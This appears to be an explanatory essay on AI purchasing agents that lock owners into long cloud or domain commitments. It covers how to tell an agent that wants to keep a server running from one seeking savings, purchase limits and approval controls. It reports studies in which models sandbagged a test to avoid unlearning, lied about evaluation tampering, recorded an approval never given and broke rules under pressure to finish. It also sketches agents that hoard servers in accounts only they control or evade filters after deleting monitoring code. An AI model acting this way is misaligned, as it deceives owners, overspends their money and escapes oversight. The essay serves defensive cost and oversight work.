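MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. With two options, the score runs from 0, when the assumption doesn't help, to ln 2, or about 0.69, when it predicts every choice. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores

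0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19

Suppose an agent sees 100 price lists, each with a long plan and a monthly plan, and always picks the cheaper. If the long plan is cheaper on every list, the agent scores 0.69 for saving money but also 0.69 for keeping a server as long as possible. If the monthly plan is cheaper on half the lists, the agent still scores 0.69 for saving money but 0 for keeping the server. An observer who has only records of discounted purchases can't get this second result, however many records they have.

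The score may not show whether an agent wants a server for its own sake or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice affects a final goal only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for that step as for the goal. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that maximises its expected time in operation from one that stays in operation only to collect more reward. Because the two can behave identically, the paper proposes looking for differences in their internal structure. An observer of a purchasing agent might also learn something by waiting until the work is done, because an agent that needed the server only for that work would then have no further use for it.

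*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind is objective. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. An agent that keeps a server might want the server itself or only to avoid interruptions. This is a fair objection to any claim about what an agent really wants, but an owner can make do with a reliable prediction of whether the agent will buy another long plan when it would save nothing.

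### Can the agent's reasoning reveal its motive?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it takes much less work than running experiments. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, recommends reading this reasoning first to form hypotheses about a model's motives, then changing the situation to test them. The written reasoning does not always accurately describe the model's motives.

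In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues compared a model's stated reasons with the causes they found by experiment. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors from a company whose files showed that its main client used its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its actions, it gave many reasons at once, and ethics was not the most common. Yet removing the ethical content from the files cut the disclosure rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. An agent that says it bought a plan for the discount may be right, but the observer should still check what it does without the discount.

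The same study shows that an apparent wish to survive can turn out to be confusion about what the user wants. Two models deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that developers would "unlearn" them rather than deploy them if they scored above 50%. When the researchers made it clearer that the user wasn't asking for a low score, the rate of deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for DeepSeek R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. The shutdown experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* had a similar result once the instructions were clear.

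A simpler clarification worked less well. When the researchers told R1 only that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, often because it gave more weight to the document about the consequences. A purchasing agent could likewise give less weight to a line saying that a project ends in month eight than to another file that describes three years of work.

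Researchers can also use tools that read a model's internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three such tools in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. They knew the answers because they had made each edit and sampled the model's responses. Claude did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

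The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never whether one had caused the other. In a purchasing agent, they might detect thoughts about both the discount and staying in operation without showing which one mattered. Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may be more useful for detecting something like deliberate concealment. For now, Karvonen and colleagues treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

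### Agents that recognise a test

Suppose acquirers recognise the no-discount offer as a test half the time and then behave like savers. They would buy the plan 47.5% of the time instead of 90%. In the earlier example, a purchase would then raise the estimated chance of acquisition from 1% to about 9% instead of 15%, and a refusal would lower it to 0.56% instead of 0.1%. Recognition therefore weakens the evidence from a refusal more than the evidence from a purchase.

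A model that notices a situation is artificial doesn't always act differently. In the experiment with the investor email, Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. Singh and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the artificial setting without trying to game the result. But they could count only the runs in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

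A harmless agent can also look guilty if it recognises the test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study in which Gemini models realised that a setting was testing for a particular misaligned action and deliberately took that action. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that test environments can be contrived in many ways. A contract that costs 10% more than no contract might well look like a trick. A slightly cheaper short plan, or a changed end date in a project file, would seem more natural.

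### Innocent explanations for a suspicious purchase

An agent may buy an overpriced plan because it can't do the arithmetic. An observer can check for this by asking a similar question that has a right answer, such as which plan on the price list is cheapest for eight months. Fish and colleagues did this kind of check by giving models a stated interest rate. If the agent often gets the answer wrong, the observer can't infer much about its motive from what it buys.

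A habit learned in training is harder to rule out. Suppose 1% of agents are acquirers, 94% are savers and 5% have learned to pick the longest plan, which they do 90% of the time at any price. If an agent buys a plan with no discount, the chance that it is an acquirer is then 9% rather than 15%. Repeating the test many times would rule out ordinary savers, but the chance of acquisition could never rise above one in six, because habitual buyers are five times as common as acquirers and respond in the same way. The observer needs a test that separates these two groups, such as the choice of account. A habit of buying long plans gives an agent no reason to want control of the plans.

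An agent might also stick with an earlier decision just because it was its own. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues had models find a note about tampering with an evaluation. R1 lied about the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier instance of itself, but in 7.4% when it came from a human employee. They tentatively attribute the difference to R1 trying to be consistent with itself. An agent like this could renew a three-year plan mainly because an earlier session had bought one.

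An agent guarding against a shortage may have a good reason to pay a surcharge for a guaranteed machine. The observer can offer the same guarantee by the month. An agent that wanted only the capacity should take that offer and cancel when the project ends.

A large discount could hide an agent's weaker interest in keeping the server, so an observer should repeat the other tests after removing the discount. Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the company's location in the investor email from Myanmar to Sweden. The rate at which Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem fell only from 65% to 59%, but after they had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

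All of this requires the owner to reconstruct the purchase from the agent's messages and files and a copy of the price list the agent saw. The owner needs the copy because the seller may have changed its offers by the time anyone investigates.

Researchers could measure how reliable the tests are before an owner has to depend on them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests creating two models that take the same bad action, one intentionally and one by mistake, and asking an investigator to tell them apart. For purchases, one agent could be secretly instructed to keep a server running, while the other is told only to get the lowest monthly bill. Both would buy the three-year plan for the eight-month project.

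### Does the motive matter?

The owner of the eight-month project owes the same amount whatever the agent's purpose was. An owner who only wants to limit the cost can restrict what the agent may buy without investigating that purpose.

The motive matters more for whether that restriction will work. The same post makes this point about a model that deletes the code its developers use to monitor it. If the model was confused, a filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that deleted the code on purpose will find a way around the filter. Similarly, an owner can probably stop a saver from buying three-year plans by forbidding commitments longer than a month, but an acquirer might obey the rule and use the same money to prepay for several one-month servers in accounts that only it controls.

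## Which purchase rules keep the discount and limit the lock-in?

Forbidding commitments longer than a month would have kept the agent from buying the three-year plan for the eight-month project, but the owner would also lose nearly every discount on services needed for years. An owner can keep much more of the saving by limiting the total owed, the length of the term, and the share of the owner's usage that an agent may commit.

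### A monthly limit misses most of the cost

Suppose an owner lets an agent spend $100 a month. A three-year plan at $90 a month fits within that limit but commits the owner to $3,240. A nine-year domain registration at $10.59 a year also fits, because it costs about $95 in total.

Both examples are illustrations, and a .com name now costs slightly more. A registrar has paid at least $11.17 a year per name since 1 November, including ICANN's 20-cent fee, according to *.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026* (2026). The limit still allows eight years at that price, for $89.36. But the limit resets every month, so an agent could register a different name for eight years each month, and after a year its owner would have paid $1,072 for 96 years of registrations.

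A monthly limit is still worth having because it can stop on-demand overspending like the $6,531 bill in the DN42 case. But a limit such as Stripe's default of $100 a month doesn't control commitments. It can even encourage them, since a long plan has the lowest monthly price.

### Limit what is owed, and for how long

A limit on total outstanding obligation caps what the owner would lose by stopping today. For the $90 plan, that loss is $3,240 on the day of purchase and $2,160 a year later. A limit of $1,200 would block this plan but allow a one-year plan at up to $100 a month.

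The count has to include money already paid for future months. Otherwise an agent could get around the limit by prepaying, because an owner who has paid all $3,240 upfront no longer owes anything. If the owner can cancel the plan, only the cancellation fee and any money the seller would keep should count.

This kind of limit works only if someone keeps a complete record of the owner's commitments. Three agents with separate limits of $1,200 could commit the same owner to $3,600, and no seller would see the other sellers' contracts. The limit can also block good purchases. With a limit of $9,000, an agent couldn't buy the $18,000 plan even for a project that was certain to last three years.

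A maximum term is easier to check, because the seller normally states the term, but it doesn't limit the amount committed. One-year plans for 100 servers at $700 a month each would cost $840,000, so an owner who sets a maximum term also needs a limit on the total.

The agent should measure the term from today to the date of the last payment or the end of the service, whichever is later, because AWS customers can queue a reservation to start years from now, and a Microsoft customer who exchanges a reservation starts a new term. Some products also have a minimum term, such as the two years that Cloudflare's *Create Registration* gives for .ai domain names. An agent with a one-year maximum would have to ask its owner before buying a .ai domain.

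### Commit to only part of the steady use

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Reserving infrastructure capacity* tells staff to reserve for one year at a time and to cover at most 70% of the infrastructure they would consider reserving. Infrastructure must have existed for at least a year to be considered. Test and development systems qualify only if staff can't easily switch them off outside working hours.

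Under these rules, an agent couldn't have bought any commitment for the eight-month project. But the waiting period costs money when a project lasts. At the same prices, a year on demand costs $12,000 and a one-year plan costs $8,400, so the owner of a long project would pay $3,600 for the extra certainty.

The 70% cap protects against a partial fall in use. Suppose a company's machines cost $100 an hour on demand and it can get a 30% discount. It pays $70 an hour if it commits to all of them, or $79 if it commits to 70% of them ($49 for the commitment and $30 on demand). If use then falls by 30%, the remaining machines would cost $70 on demand, so the full commitment saves nothing, while the smaller one costs $49 and saves $21. The cap helps much less if the whole project ends, because the company still pays $49 an hour for machines it doesn't need.

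An agent could easily miscalculate the commitment needed for a target level of coverage. AWS measures a Savings Plan commitment at discounted prices. At a 30% discount, a commitment of $70 an hour therefore covers $100 of on-demand use, and the correct commitment for 70% coverage is $49. An example in the Ministry of Justice's *Assessment and Purchase of Savings Plans* turns usage of $100 an hour into a commitment of $70, which is right only if the $100 is already at discounted prices.

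AWS's Savings Plans Purchase Analyzer does this conversion. According to *Introducing Target Coverage in Savings Plans Purchase Analyzer*, the customer enters a coverage percentage from 10% to 100%, and the tool calculates the hourly commitment from past usage and existing plans. Its "Recommended" mode instead looks for the commitment that saves the most. The owner therefore has to tell the agent which mode to use, and neither mode accounts for when a project will end.

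Buying in stages lets a company adjust its commitments more often. AWS's *How can I use rolling Savings Plans to reduce commitment risk?* describes a customer who wants to commit $10 an hour and buys a one-year plan for about a quarter of that every three months. From the end of the first year, one plan expires every three months, and the customer can renew it, replace it with a smaller one or let it lapse.

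The main cost is the saving lost in the first year. The plans cover 25% of the target in the first quarter, then 50%, 75% and 100%, so the customer gets only about 62.5% of the full saving that year. AWS also notes that a customer using three-year terms would need 12 overlapping plans to have the same quarterly choice.

If all use stops at once, staggering plans avoids the worst timing but doesn't reduce the expected loss. A single one-year plan has between 0 and 12 months left when use stops, or six on average. Four staggered one-year plans have between 4.5 and 7.5 months left per plan, also six on average. Staggering is more useful when demand changes gradually or predictably. For example, *Shaved Ice* calculates a saving of about 1% over a four-week holiday period in the best case, where old plans expire just as demand falls.

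If a limit applies to each order separately, small purchases can also add up to more than the limit. The owner's limit should apply to the total of all the agent's plans.

### What does a one-year rule cost?

If the service in the eight-month example were needed for three years, three consecutive one-year plans would cost $25,200 and the three-year plan would cost $18,000. A one-year rule would therefore cost $7,200 more, but it would still save $10,800 compared with paying on demand, 60% of what the three-year plan would save.

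The share of the three-year discount that a one-year plan keeps varies by seller. *Shaved Ice* lists discounts of 28% for one year and 52% for three on one family of AWS machines, so the one-year plan keeps 54% of the three-year discount. On two Google families, the discounts are 37% for one year and 55% for three, so the one-year plan keeps 67%.

For its plan starting in May 2025, the Ministry of Justice put 30% of its commitment on a three-year term and the rest on a one-year term. It says this saves more than three one-year plans in a row, though its general guidance, last reviewed in February 2026, still has the one-year rule. The FinOps Foundation's *Strategic AWS Cloud Commitment Management in the FinOps Framework* recommends three-year terms for 60% of steady use and aims to cover 85% to 95% of usage, but it suggests a 30% share for organisations that are new to this.

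The table applies these shares to ten machines at the prices in the eight-month example. It assumes the company commits to all ten and can't return or reuse a plan.

| Share on three-year plans | Total if all ten run for three years | Total if all ten stop after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $252,000 | $84,000 |
| 30% | $230,400 | $112,800 |
| 60% | $208,800 | $141,600 |
| All | $180,000 | $180,000 |

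Moving three machines to three-year plans saves $21,600 if the work continues and costs $28,800 if everything stops early. For most companies with ten machines, use is more likely to fall partway than to stop completely. A company that shrinks from ten machines to three still gets full value from three long plans, so these plans suit the machines it is least likely to stop needing.

That is the best case for accepting a three-year commitment. A three-year commitment also makes sense for a single project if another team would take over the machine, or if the project's yearly chance of stopping is well below 32%, the point at which one-year plans become cheaper in the earlier calculation. In these situations, an owner who insists on one-year terms is paying for protection it probably doesn't need.

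### Paying someone else to take the risk

An owner can also get a three-year price while another company bears most of the risk. Archera insures commitments that it buys in the customer's own AWS account. After 30 days, it can remove a commitment from the account instead of refunding the unused part. Its monthly premium is a share of the saving, and the share is higher for shorter, more flexible terms. The premium stops if the commitment stops saving money.

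In the eight-month example, the three-year plan saves $500 a month. If the premium were 30% of that saving, an invented figure, the owner would pay $650 a month in total. The project would cost $5,200, compared with $8,000 on demand, and the owner would owe nothing afterwards. The insured plan would cost less per month than the $700 one-year plan if the premium were below 40% of the saving.

But if the project was certain to last three years, the owner would pay $5,400 in premiums for protection it never used.

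### A better instruction

"Get the lowest monthly bill" leaves out most of what the agent needs to know. For the eight-month project, an owner could write something like this:

> Choose the plan with the lowest expected total cost, including everything I would still owe after the work stops. The work should end after eight months, but there is a 20% chance that it continues for three years. Work out each plan's cost in both cases, including any fee for leaving early and any refund I could actually get. Include the option of paying on demand now and deciding later whether to commit. Treat money paid a year from now as 8% cheaper than money paid today. Don't count savings on capacity we wouldn't use. If you don't know how long we will need something, ask me. Before you buy anything that lasts longer than a month, send me the end date, the total cost and the cost of leaving early, and wait for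 my answer.

Ignoring interest, and assuming that prices stay the same, the agent should get these results:

| Choice | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Three-year plan now | $18,000 |
| On demand throughout | $13,600 |
| One-year plans, renewed if needed | $11,760 |
| On demand for eight months, then a three-year plan if the work continues | $11,600 |

The cheapest choice is to wait to commit the owner until it is clear whether the work will continue. The instruction mentions deciding later because an agent that compared only the plans on the seller's price list would miss this option.

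The owner's 20% is a guess, but a rough guess is often enough. At these prices, buying the three-year plan on the first day is cheapest only if the chance of continuing is above about 57%.

### Why the instruction is not enough

Models sometimes break rules that they have read and understood. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could fully complete only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the instruction, and in 32.2% when the same rule was in an internal document.

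Many owners tell agents to keep going until a task is done. When Lee and colleagues did this and sent the models back to work whenever they stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. The models had nearly always seen the rule in the document before they broke it. An owner should therefore put purchase limits in the instruction itself instead of relying on a company policy the agent has to look up.

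One task was to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. When the two-signature rule was in a document, Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, sent the money through a procedure it had just noted was meant for payments returned by a bank. When the user stated the rule, the same model did not send the money, despite six reminders to finish. In another task, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that a finance chief never gave. An agent that can mark its own purchases as approved could also record a false approval for a three-year plan.

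When the rule was in a document and the models were under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. A purchasing agent is also in an easier position, because it can usually obey a limit and still finish the job by paying on-demand rates.

That changes if the owner sets a savings target that the agent can't reach without a long commitment. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tied agents' performance to a target in 40 scenarios. The 12 models broke constraints at rates ranging from zero to 62.8%.

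### Controls that do not depend on the agent

The most reliable way to keep an agent from buying a commitment is to withhold permission to buy one. AWS has a specific permission for buying Savings Plans, but customers can't use it to allow one-year plans while blocking three-year ones, or to cap the amount. The only conditions AWS lists for it concern tags, the labels customers attach to their resources.

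Denying that permission also leaves the agent other ways to buy commitments. Buying Reserved Instances for EC2 requires a separate permission, which Trend Micro tells its customers to check for, and AWS's *IAM policy to prevent the purchase of DynamoDB reserved capacity* describes another for that database service. Giving an agent only the permissions its task requires is safer than blocking each kind of purchase separately. None of these controls limit what an agent with a payment card can buy from other sellers.

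An owner who wants the agent to make some purchases can put a small program between the agent and the seller. The program holds the purchasing permission, checks that the term and total are within the owner's limits, and places the order. Someone has to build and maintain it, which may not be worthwhile for a company that buys two plans a year. Microsoft's *Managing commitment-based discounts* recommends a simpler arrangement, in which a dedicated team or person buys commitments for the whole organisation.

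A person should approve any purchase that the limits don't clearly allow. In the FinOps Foundation's paper, approval depends on a purchase's value, and several executives sign off on the largest purchases. A ten-year domain registration for $112 would not need approval under a rule based on value alone, so the owner should also require approval for any purchase that runs past the project's end date or can't be canceled.

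At the prices in the eight-month example, each month spent waiting for approval to buy a good three-year plan costs $500. And approval doesn't help much if the approver sees only "$500 a month", because that figure also misled the agent. The request should show the end date, the total and the cost of leaving early.

Holding accounts and domains in the owner's name doesn't change the price or the discount, and it lets the owner recover what the agent bought. Cloudflare's interface for buying domains uses the owner's saved contact details unless the agent supplies others. According to Cloudflare's *Registrar API*, the owner can't yet correct those details through the same interface, so the purchasing program should reject any order with an unfamiliar name or email address. The owner should also control the recovery email and the main password for every account.

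Automatic renewal should normally be off, as it is by default for domains bought through Cloudflare's interface. If a cloud plan lapses by mistake, the owner pays the on-demand price until someone notices. A lapsed domain is more serious, because somebody else may register it. For an important domain, the owner should turn renewal on or set a reminder that doesn't depend on the agent.

The last check is to review the purchase while the owner can still return it. AWS Savings Plans can be returned only within seven days and in the same calendar month. PointFive's *Reduced Correction Window When Purchasing AWS Savings Plans Late in the Month* recommends an internal cut-off date for purchases. If the agent buys only on or before the 21st, the owner has the full seven days every month, even in February. The Ministry of Justice reviews its plans monthly, which helps track waste but would often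 be too late for a return.

Someone other than the purchasing agent should do the review, partly because the agent may not know a return is possible. AWS's *Optimizing your costs with Savings Plans recommendations and alerts* still says customers can't cancel a plan after buying it. A review in the first week can catch a wrong term or amount, but it will rarely reveal that a project will end seven months later. Cloudflare doesn't refund completed domain registrations, so the owner has to check those before the agent buys.
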